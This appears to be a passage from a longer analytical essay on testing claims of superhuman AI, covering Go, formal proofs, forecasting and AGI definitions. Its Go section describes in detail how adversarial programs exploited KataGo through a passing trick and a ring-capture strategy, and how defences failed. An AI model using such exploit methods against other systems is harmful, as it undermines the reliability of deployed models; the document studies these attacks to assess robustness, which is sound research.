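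Championships help identify the best humans at some tasks. The strongest chess and Go players have good reason to compete, because they can win titles and money, and their results are public. But nobody ranks people by how well they calm a frightened patient or explain fractions to a child who hates mathematics. The best person at either might be a nurse or a grandmother no researcher has heard of. Fame is an unreliable guide to skill, because a negotiator may be famous for working on important deals rather than for getting good terms.

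One practical answer is an open challenge, in which the company publishes the task and the conditions and pays a large prize to anyone who beats the machine. The testers then don't have to find the best person, because people who think they can win will come forward. This should work well for tasks with quick, clear results, but it would work badly for calming patients, which takes real patients and a way of judging the outcome. If nobody claimed the prize, the company would still have to show that the people most likely to win had heard of the challenge and thought it worth their time.

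### The Go programs that amateurs could beat

Go has professional rankings and clear results, so it should be one of the easiest places to show that a machine beats everyone. Two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's greatest players, by four games to one. Lee later described Go programs as an "entity that cannot be defeated" (quoted in Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*). By 2022 the strongest program anyone could download was KataGo, which was better than AlphaGo had been.

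In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves, but this one played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves and could check how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position.

The first version exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points. This worked almost every time when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing too early, and the method failed in all 1,000 test games.

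They ran the training again, and the program found a different weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

When KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, which Wang and colleagues estimate is enough to make it much stronger than any human, it lost 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games to the attacking program. When it examined 10 million positions, which takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the attacking program took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

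The attacking program was bad at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it convincingly, according to *Human games*, a page of the project's game records. Yet the program could beat KataGo, which could beat the best professionals.

People could also learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the program's games and then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would be virtually certain to beat anyone. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports that he won 14 of 15 games without further help from a computer.

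### Winning on average and being unbeatable

Before these games, people could easily have confused two claims about KataGo: that it wins most even games against the best professionals when they play normally, and that nobody can reliably beat it, whatever strategy they use. Only the first was true in 2022. AlphaGo's victory over Lee had been evidence for that kind of claim, but not for the second.

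The rule of three applies to the first claim but not to the second. If KataGo had won 1,000 games in a row against professionals, the testers could have concluded that it would lose at most about 0.3 per cent of such games. It could still lose 97 per cent of its games against the ring trick, because the professionals weren't using it. Ordinary use was a poor way to search for counterexamples. Go players had been practising against KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the weakness before a program built to find counterexamples did.

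The result also complicates the idea that a machine can be better than every person at a task. The definition assumes that testers can rank everyone. In Go they can do this with ratings, which combine results against many opponents, and KataGo would come first. But if "better" means winning head to head, there is no single ranking, and KataGo lost to Pelrine. A company that claims its machine has beaten everyone should therefore specify which meaning of "better" it is using.

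Later evidence supports the first claim. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, won two of three games against KataGo, but he had a head start of two stones, worth about 18 points. Before the match he said that beating AI in an even game was "currently impossible" (International Business Times Australia, *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, 2026). The press reports describe him building territory and choosing one fight well, and don't mention the ring trick.

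The match also showed how badly experts can misjudge the gap between the best human and the best machine. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), many had predicted that even one win would be a success for Shin, and some analysts thought a top player might need a head start of six stones. But three games are too few to show how many stones would make the sides equal. If two were the right number, Shin would still have had a 50% chance of winning the series. He said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

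### Three attempts to repair the weakness

The obvious response to a counterexample is to fix it. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games from positions in which a ring was already forming. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's creator, who posts as lightvector, explained that this mostly helped when the capture was only a few moves away. An opponent who set the trap earlier could probably still win, because KataGo would need many more rounds of training to detect it that early.

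Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. For one, they had the attacker and the defender take turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced the type of neural network that most Go programs use with a vision transformer, in case the network's design caused the weakness. They then trained new attackers against each defended program. In the last column of the table, the defended program examined 65,536 positions before each move.

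| Defence | Against the original attacker | Games lost to a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on examples of the trick | Never lost | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Rarely lost | 42% |
| A different type of network | Lost 2.5% of games with less look-ahead | 78% |

The defences helped somewhat. After the nine rounds, one new attacker won 81 per cent of games when the defender examined 512 positions a move, but only 4 per cent when it examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack took little compute compared with finding it. But new attackers kept finding variations, most of them still based on rings, that a human player would have handled easily. One used a different trick, getting KataGo to give away two stones needlessly and lose the game as a result.

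A company that has repaired every known failure therefore can't assume that none are left. Better evidence would come from having people who didn't design the repair search the repaired machine for new failures.

How much this shows about other tasks is uncertain. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues suspect that other kinds of AI might be harder to protect, because Go has a small set of legal moves and the programs are far better than people on average. The worry seems most relevant to tasks where somebody gains from making the machine fail, such as negotiation or computer security, and less relevant to tasks like translating a recipe, where the user has no reason to look for sentences the machine will get wrong.

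Human champions may have hidden weaknesses too, but nobody can search for them by playing millions of games against an unchanging copy of Lee Sedol. A person would notice the trick after a few losses and stop falling for it, whereas the version of KataGo in these experiments couldn't learn between games. A fair contest should probably let the machine learn from its defeats if the person can. Tseng and colleagues suggest a defence of this kind for future work, but they didn't test one.

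### Why no algorithm can certify every program

Testing would be unnecessary if someone could calculate from a program's code whether it beats everyone. A theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice proved in 1953 rules out a general method for doing this. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves that way. The theorem applies only to what programs do, not to features of their code such as its length. Majumdar applies it to AGI, and the same reasoning applies to beating every human at every task.

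The proof assumes that such an algorithm, called the checker, exists and derives a contradiction. Let *S* be a program that beats everyone. For any other program *P*, we can write a program *Q* that runs *P*, ignores the result, and then behaves exactly like *S*.

If *P* eventually stops, *Q* goes on to beat everyone, but if *P* runs for ever, *Q* never starts on any task and so beats no one. The checker's verdict on *Q* would therefore reveal whether *P* stops. But Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

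This obstacle is weaker than it may sound, because in the proof *Q* can spend a century running *P* before it starts work, which no real test would allow. If the list of tasks is finite and each has a time limit, a tester could in principle run the program on all of them. The difficulty returns if the list never ends and later tasks allow ever more time. Majumdar's definition of AGI includes limits on time and computing power, so Rice's theorem applies to it less directly than he suggests.

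More importantly, the theorem only rules out a method that works for every program, and a tester usually cares about just one. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever freeze, but engineers can still test the software in a particular aircraft and sometimes prove that it is free of certain faults.

For some games, people have proved that a machine is unbeatable. In 1994 nobody could show that the draughts program Chinook was better than Marion Tinsley. In 2007 its developers finished a huge computation which proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and a program that uses their results can never lose. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, according to Wang and colleagues, which is too many for anyone to do the same. Most human work has no agreed set of rules on which to base a proof. Evidence about Go programs and most other systems therefore has to come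 from random samples and deliberate searches for failures.

### Tools, AI teachers and large teams

The result also depends on how much help the humans get. Yampolskiy compares machines with people who have no computers, and lists abilities that he thinks such people could never learn efficiently, including working out a password from the sound of someone typing. He adds that a simple calculator wouldn't help. But a person who could record the typing and analyse it with a program would, for practical purposes, have that ability.

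The company would get the most convincing result by giving people every form of help except the machine it is testing. A machine that won under those conditions would also beat people with less help, unless the help was getting in their way. Yampolskiy argues that as AI improves, the human member of a human–machine team will become a "useless bottleneck". If he is right, a contest against people with AI assistants would become a contest between the new machine and the assistants. He offers no measurements, however, and whether people hold their assistants back probably depends on the task.

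Banning AI during the contest doesn't remove its influence, because people can learn from it beforehand. In his second game, Shin followed a sequence of more than 50 moves without a mistake, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. The sequence was one of the long, complicated openings that entered Go after AlphaGo. The professional player Park Jung-sang told The Korea Times that without ten years of training with AI, people would have struggled even with a head start of three stones. Pelrine had no computer beside him when he beat KataGo, but he had learned his strategy from one.

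A claim that a machine beats every human needs a date because human players can improve. The best player of 2026 has studied games played since 2016, and someone who studies the machine that beats everyone this year may learn to beat it next year.

Yampolskiy thought that even all the AI abilities of 2020 combined might not outperform "humanity as a whole". For long projects and large teams, the main difficulty is collecting enough results. To compare a machine with teams of 100 people on 30 year-long projects, testers would have to pay for 3,000 person-years of skilled work. Even if the machine won all 30, the rule of three means it could still lose about 10 per cent of such projects. Testing one team per project also isn't enough to find the best team, and that team's result may depend heavily on luck. The developer would probably replace the machine before the first project was finished.

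Testers could save money by using completed projects, such as the design of a bridge or the development of a drug. They would know what the team achieved and roughly how long it took. But the machine may have read about the project during training, and the published record will include discoveries that the original team had to make for itself. A project that a company has just finished and kept confidential would be safer. Testers could give the machine only what the team knew on its first day, then ask specialists to compare the two results without telling them which one the machine produced.

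## Can people recognise work better than any human's?

Specialists who compare a machine's bridge design with a human team's need to recognise which is better. They may be able to do this even if no person could have produced the machine's design, because checking a result often takes much less skill than producing it. For example, few people could quickly find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633, but anyone given the answer, 89 and 97, can confirm it with a pencil.

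### Work that a weaker judge can check

Outsiders can check some kinds of result without being good at the task themselves.

| Result | How to check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A win in a game | Apply the rules | Strategies that nobody tried |
| A dated forecast | Wait for the date | Luck, if there are few forecasts |
| A measured outcome | Count the money, sales or recoveries | Effects that nobody measured |
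| A formal proof | Run a program that checks each step | A difference between the statement proved and the one intended |

Better forecasts take the longest to recognise. Suppose that each event in a long series has a 70 per cent chance of happening. A machine always forecasts 70 per cent, and the best human forecaster always forecasts 60. A common scoring rule squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The machine scores better than the person when an event happens (0.09 against 0.16) but worse when it doesn't (0.49 against 0.36).

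The machine's average score is 0.21 and the person's is 0.22, where lower is better, although the person does better on 30 per cent of the events. The machine's expected lead would reach twice its standard error, a common allowance for luck, after about 340 independent events. The judge doesn't need to be good at forecasting, only to wait for the outcomes and calculate the scores.

Measuring outcomes can give an answer sooner. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. A judge doesn't need to be persuasive to add up donations. However, beating professional canvassers as a group is easier than beating the best canvasser, and the total doesn't show whether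 donors later regretted giving.

### Jobs where nobody sees the alternative

The persuasion study also suggests a problem with judging work that has no agreed measure of success. If a machine argues better than debate champions, a panel that reads its defence of an economic plan may prefer the plan because of the defence. Testers could remove some of this advantage by having someone else rewrite the machine's plan and a human's in the same plain style, but the panel would still have to judge which plan was better.

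Sam Altman's test for superintelligence is whether a machine can do a better job than any person as president, chief executive or head of a large laboratory. This test is also hard to apply, because a country has only one president at a time. If unemployment fell by two points under a machine, nobody could observe what the best human president would have achieved in the same four years. Economists can estimate this by studying similar countries, but if their estimates differ by more than two points, they can't tell whether the machine did better.

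Companies are easier to test because there are many of them. Suppose that yearly profit growth varies between firms with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and that a machine adds 5 points on average. It would be expensive but possible to assign firms at random to the machine or to human chief executives. Each group would need about 290 firms for the expected difference to be twice its standard error.

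Even then, the test would compare the machine only with the average chief executive in the sample. To compare it with the best one, testers would need to know how much of her success was luck, which is hard to measure because she can't run 290 firms at once. A similar test for presidents would have too few countries, since there are fewer than 200, and few voters would accept a president chosen by lottery.

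A tester could instead examine only the parts of the job that have checkable answers. A president has to anticipate how a tax will affect prices and whether a rival will keep a treaty, and both can be turned into forecasts that can be checked on a set date. A machine that forecast these things better than anyone would have one of the skills a good president needs. It might still be bad at deciding how much inflation is worth accepting to save jobs, and a tester can't score that decision against later events.

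### Looking for contradictions

When no one can check an answer, a tester can ask several related questions and see whether the answers are consistent. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr developed this method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). They found that a chess engine gave opposite assessments of equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would sometimes get worse over time, which is impossible. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers had added a crime to his criminal record.

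A tester can prove that a forecast is flawed before the event. Suppose a machine gives a 60 per cent chance that an election will produce a majority government and, in a separate conversation, a 60 per cent chance that it won't. Under the squared scoring rule, where lower is better, the two answers together score 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, whatever the voters do. Answering 50 per cent both times would have scored 0.50. So even a tester who knows nothing about politics can tell that the machine could have done better.

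But a machine that gives 50 per cent for both questions passes this check even if the result is almost certain. So does one that gives 80 and 20 when it should give 20 and 80. The check finds some mistakes but misses any that the machine makes consistently, so passing it is poor evidence of superhuman skill.

A contradiction doesn't show that people are better, either. Human experts contradict themselves too, and a chess engine can misjudge a few positions and still beat any grandmaster. For the presidency, a tester could show the machine the same budget under two different party names. If its verdict changed, something would be wrong with the machine, but a consistent verdict might still be mistaken about the budget.

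### What a computer-checked proof establishes

Mathematicians have gone furthest in learning to accept work they can't fully check themselves. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. After four years, a panel of twelve referees was only "99 per cent sure" that the proof was right, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. Hales decided that a machine would have to check it, and he completed that check in 2014.

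Many mathematicians now use a program called Lean to check proofs. A large part of the software translates what a person or an AI model writes into a very simple logical language. A much smaller part, the kernel, then checks every step. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor who can tell whether the accounts balance without knowing the business.

People who check a proof don't always understand it. Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist, asked for a machine check of one of his own theorems because he still had doubts about it. Johan Commelin's team verified and simplified his proof without fully understanding it, according to a presentation from Lean (2026).

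However, Lean checks a proof of whatever statement the author has typed, which may not be the intended theorem. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is a whole number of 3 or more. A careless author might write "natural numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers", but in Lean the natural numbers include zero. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

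Buzzard recommends asking four questions about a proof in Lean, especially one that an AI model wrote. As Torres (2026) summarises them in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, a reader should check that the statement typed into Lean means the same as the theorem in ordinary language, that the code compiles, that it really proves that statement, and that the proof doesn't exploit a bug in Lean's kernel, which has had one before.

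Even compiling the code can be difficult. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, produced 13 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile them, and he succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

The statement can be even harder to check. An AI company called Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of a certain kind of symmetry. The statement depends on definitions that take up about 5,600 lines of code, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked all the important ones. He thinks the best evidence for the statement being right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. That is reasonable, since a false statement would have no proof, but the system could still have proved a true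 statement about slightly different objects.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an unreleased model. Xena counts 722 papers, about 45 per cent of which came with some Lean code, so more than half depended on ordinary human checking. (Other writers counted 706 results or 719 manuscripts.) Authors have since retracted three of those human-checked papers because of a sign error.

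Lean code didn't guarantee that the main result was right, because in about 38 of 290 cases the code didn't state that result. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary of the paper. The other 250 or so theorems have code that might establish the main result. In mid-November Buzzard wrote that nobody had systematically applied his tests to many of them, although he had no reason to expect failures.

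Anyone counting these results as evidence of superhuman ability should separate three groups: theorems whose statement and proof outsiders have checked, theorems with code that nobody outside OpenAI has fully examined, and papers with no code for the main claim. It would also help to know how many problems the model tried, because solving 700 out of 1,000 would show far more ability than solving 700 out of 100,000, though no mathematician has done either.

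### Has anyone checked the Riemann proof?

The most famous claim came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, says that the zeta function equals zero only at points whose real part is ½, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If it is true, a standard formula for estimating how many primes lie below a given number is never far off. For example, there are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula's error would be at most about 1.1 million.

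Alpöge published his proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" that the proof was correct. Alpöge hadn't written the statement of the hypothesis himself. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained one that experts had examined, and two independent tools confirmed that his theorem matched it exactly.

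Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same proof file. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound. The volunteers also ran the checks on an exported file that couldn't execute any malicious code hidden in the original.

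Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked all 175,187 modules and found that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The check matters because an author could prove anything by adding a false assumption. The verified result also covers a generalised hypothesis for the Dirichlet L-functions, a wider family of functions, but not every version mathematicians have proposed.

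The proof could be wrong only if all these programs had bugs that let the same error through. Xataka reports that Sutherland put the chance of anything being wrong at "approximately zero".

The code soon became much shorter. On 25 November, a team at Anthropic published versions of about 300,000 and 76,000 lines, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, finished checking the shorter version a day later. He is also writing an explanation for human readers with the help of three AI models. A draft of 22 November was 265 pages long and still lacked readable proofs of several steps.

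The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Under its rules, a solution must be published, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it, so the listing didn't mean the institute had found a mistake.

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that the machine check misses the point of a proof, which should be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. Their objection concerns which task the machine has done, not whether the theorem is true. Alpöge and Claude have established that the hypothesis is true, which everyone before them failed to do, but the work of showing mathematicians why it is true is unfinished, and people are doing part of it.

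### How much of the work was Claude's?

Lean can check a proof without information about who thought of it. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive steps but describes a real contribution of his own. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov had relied on a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced it with a series of linked transformations, whose length Claude determined. He admits he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude supplied.

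In a news report quoted by Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* cites the BBC as reporting that the work took six weeks. Torres cites a Quanta Magazine account of months of expert guidance, and contrasts this with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. On this evidence, a mathematician with Claude did something that no mathematician had done alone, though Claude might not have been able to do it without him.

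An experiment could separate Claude's contribution from the expert's. Researchers could give another famous open problem to Claude alone, to Claude with several different experts, and to the same experts with an older model. If Claude did as well alone as with the best expert, the expert's guidance would matter less than Strogatz thinks. Reusing the Riemann problem would no longer work, because later models may learn the published proof in training.

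There may also be a human proof of the Riemann hypothesis. On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, became public. He had worked on it for almost twelve years without AI. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad of Stanford, called it credible and without major gaps, but Masullo himself said it was not ready to submit, and readers using AI models reported problems within hours. If he or others can repair the draft, the Riemann hypothesis will no longer be an example of something only a machine could do, and will mainly show how much faster the work can go with a machine.

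Credit is more disputed for OpenAI's September claim to have solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. By late November many people found the result credible, but it had no formal recognition, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

OpenAI reportedly spent millions of dollars and used 10,000 agents. It took up the problem after hearing that rival researchers, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, were close to a solution. They had been using Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster says that OpenAI's agents used the same approach as he and Alpöge had. Some critics also allege that OpenAI used unpublished work that mathematicians had shared with its AI tools, but OpenAI strongly denies any wrongdoing.

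Knowing that a problem is nearly solved helps a team, even if it doesn't misuse anyone's private work. The team can spend millions of dollars on the question without much fear that the answer is out of reach. If it also knows the approach, it can skip most of the dead ends. The finished proof would be just as correct, but weaker evidence that the machine could have found it without help. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that on 20 November, soon after OpenAI's result, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger one.

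A similar dispute arose in biology in September 2026, when Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, as The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*. Experiments can show whether an enzyme does what Anthropic claims, but finding out what Claude added would require comparing its conclusions with everything the group had already told it. A dated record of prompts and uploaded files, kept by someone outside the company, would settle more of these disputes than another experiment could.

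### Musk, LeCun and the missing self-driving car

Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, said that the Riemann proof showed superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun replied on X that there were still no level-5 self-driving cars, which could drive anywhere a person could. He noted that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while Musk has billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot could come close to what an eight-year-old does without training, according to NDTV (2026).

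Musk's inference goes much too far, because a result that no human had achieved shows superiority only at that task. Even if someone had drawn the Riemann hypothesis at random from a list of every cognitive task, one success would be consistent with failing at up to 95 per cent of the list, at the 95 per cent confidence level usually used for the rule of three. Mathematicians did not draw it at random, and AI companies work on mathematics partly because a computer can check the answers.

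Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a better argument for taking the result as a sign of something broader. He says that people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, so nobody can accuse the companies of picking an easy famous problem afterwards. He thinks the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can test conclusively, including improving AI, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

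The proof surprised forecasters. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, had given a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another of the Clay Institute's prize problems by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Their surprise is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what machines won't be able to do next year.

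But Yudkowsky's argument, unlike Musk's, is about what companies could build with these methods, not what already exists. Yudkowsky's argument also leaves out tasks without a clear test, such as most of a president's work. *Understanding AI* describes a possible world where AI can solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggles to plan a wedding. Researchers could check Yudkowsky's prediction by testing whether the best models soon beat every expert at several testable skills far from mathematics, such as forecasting elections or designing drugs.

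Kit Yates makes a narrower claim than Musk. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he expects people to look back on the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in mathematics, arguably the hardest of mental endeavours. The hundreds of other results from 2026 support him. Some evidence also suggests that the machines aren't only using familiar methods faster. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, found many known ideas in OpenAI's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement. The Riemann proof looked completely different to him at first glance, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Still, mathematicians also choose which questions are worth asking and explain the answers to each other, and nobody has yet shown that a machine does either better than all of them.

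LeCun's reply needs as much scrutiny as Musk's claim. Failing at one task refutes "better than every human at every task" only if the claim covers that task. Most definitions of superintelligence cover cognitive tasks, so LeCun's robot examples are easy to exclude. His comparison with cats is irrelevant to whether machines beat people.

Driving is harder to exclude. A computer can work the steering and brakes electronically, so it doesn't need hands or feet. The rest is mostly seeing the road, predicting what other people will do and deciding how to respond, which all look like cognitive work. Anyone who wants to leave driving out should say so before the test and give a reason that doesn't depend on who would win.

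One user replied to LeCun that superhuman self-driving cars were already carrying paying customers. Both could be right. A car might crash less often than human drivers in the cities where it operates and still be unable to handle a snowy mountain track that a local farmer drives every day. Level-5 driving requires range as well as safety, so the reply doesn't answer LeCun's point about level 5. But it does show that machines can be better or worse than people at "driving", depending on whether the word means taxi rides in a mapped city or any journey a person could make.

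LeCun's comparison of 20 hours with billions of hours is about how fast machines learn. Slow learning would count against a claim of AGI under ARC Prize's definition, which requires learning as efficiently as people do. Most definitions of superintelligence are based only on results, so a machine that needed a billion hours of practice to become the best driver in the world would meet them. Another user objected that the 17-year-old had really had 17 years of training, which is true but comes to only about 150,000 hours, even counting sleep.

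It is also unclear which machine Musk and LeCun were arguing about. Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, but other systems drive cars, and neither man offered evidence of how Claude would drive. If superintelligence has to be one system, Claude's mathematics can't be combined with another system's driving. If a collection of specialised systems counts, LeCun needs a task at which every existing machine does worse than some person, and level-5 driving is a good candidate. But if the definition requires only "essentially all" tasks, one exception wouldn't be enough, and he would have to show that machines still do a substantial share of all tasks badly.

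## How do forecasts, contracts and laws write the thresholds down?

Forecasts, contracts and laws need written thresholds that other people can apply, sometimes years later, whereas Musk and LeCun could disagree about superintelligence without anyone having to rule on it. A forecasting site must eventually settle its questions, business partners must know when a payment ends, and a regulator must know which models a law covers.

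### Metaculus's two AGI questions

Many published timelines for AGI come from Metaculus, an online platform where members of the public submit forecasts. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and*, asks for the date of a single system that can do four things a typical college-educated person would find easy:

- Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest.
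- Score at least 90 per cent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to when only common sense can settle it.
- Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play.

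Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly* (2020) sets a higher bar. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* has a copy of the criteria from March 2026, and the prediction market site Manifold has an earlier version in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly*. The system must:

- Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine.
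- Control a robot well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions.
- Average at least 90 per cent on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.
- Solve at least 90 per cent of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt.

These criteria are far more specific than any company's definition of AGI. They name the tasks, require success on all of them, and limit practice or attempts where that matters. But the two questions use different comparison groups. The general AI question requires only that "at least some humans" can complete each task, and they can be different humans for different tasks. The MMLU paper estimates that specialists answering questions in their own subjects would average about 90 per cent, so probably nobody alive could meet all four criteria.

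The medians for the two questions have moved closer together.

| Date of forecasts | Weakly general AI | First general AI system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | about 12 years |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

The forecasts haven't moved steadily. *Forecasting AGI* (Ånestrand, 2025) reports that the median for the general AI question in February 2025 was around the middle of 2030, earlier than it is now. The median for weakly general AI was still June 2028 in Metaculus's June 2026 figures. By late October, it had moved more than nine months earlier. GPT-6 Astra launched during that period.

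In the October forecasts, a quarter of the probability for weakly general AI lay before 23 September 2026, which was already about a month past. Some forecasters may not have updated their entries, but the question's rules may also explain the early date. The general AI question uses the date when the winning system was first publicly described, even if judges decide much later that it qualifies. If the weaker question works the same way, forecasters can reasonably think that a qualifying system already exists but hasn't been confirmed.

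### A superintelligence that arrives too early

casens (2021), in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, asks how long superintelligence will take to follow weakly general AI. The question counts a system as superintelligent if it can do any task that humans could do in 2021 at least as well as the best humans in each field. Yudkowsky's definition requires a significant lead wherever a lead is possible, whereas this one accepts a tie. It also fixes the date of the human competition, which stops people from raising the bar by studying the machine's methods.

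The median in October 2026 was 28.1 months, with half the probability between about 8 and 117 months. Adding 28 months to the median for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the first general AI system. But a machine that could do any human task as well as the best humans could also do the tasks in the test for that system, such as assembling a model Ferrari and answering multiple-choice questions, so it should not arrive before the first general AI system does.

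Medians of separate forecasts don't add up exactly, which explains part of the mismatch. The crowds also differ, since 357 people answered the superintelligence question and about 1,900 answered the general AI one. But the mismatch suggests that many forecasters respond more to the word in the title than to the criteria underneath. Quoting the medians as dates for "AGI" and "superintelligence" encourages readers to do the same.

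### Can anyone settle the questions?

Precise criteria can still become unusable. The Loebner Prize contest last ran in 2019, and no program ever won its silver medal. Metaculus resolved its question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) as "Ambiguous". For the weakly general AI question, the platform's administrators had to work out what sort of test the medal would have required, partly from transcripts of judges asking chatbots Winograd-style questions. One forecaster noticed that a judge could identify most commercial models as AI by asking for something their developers forbid.

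In February 2026 Ethan Mollick counted three of the four criteria for weakly general AI as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. But the question requires one system to meet all four criteria, and he named three systems. GPT-3 also scored only about 78 per cent on Winogrande, a harder version of the Winograd challenge that the question gives as an example, according to OpenAI's paper on the model. Newer models could probably pass both the SAT and Winograd parts, but someone still needs to run all four tests on one of them.

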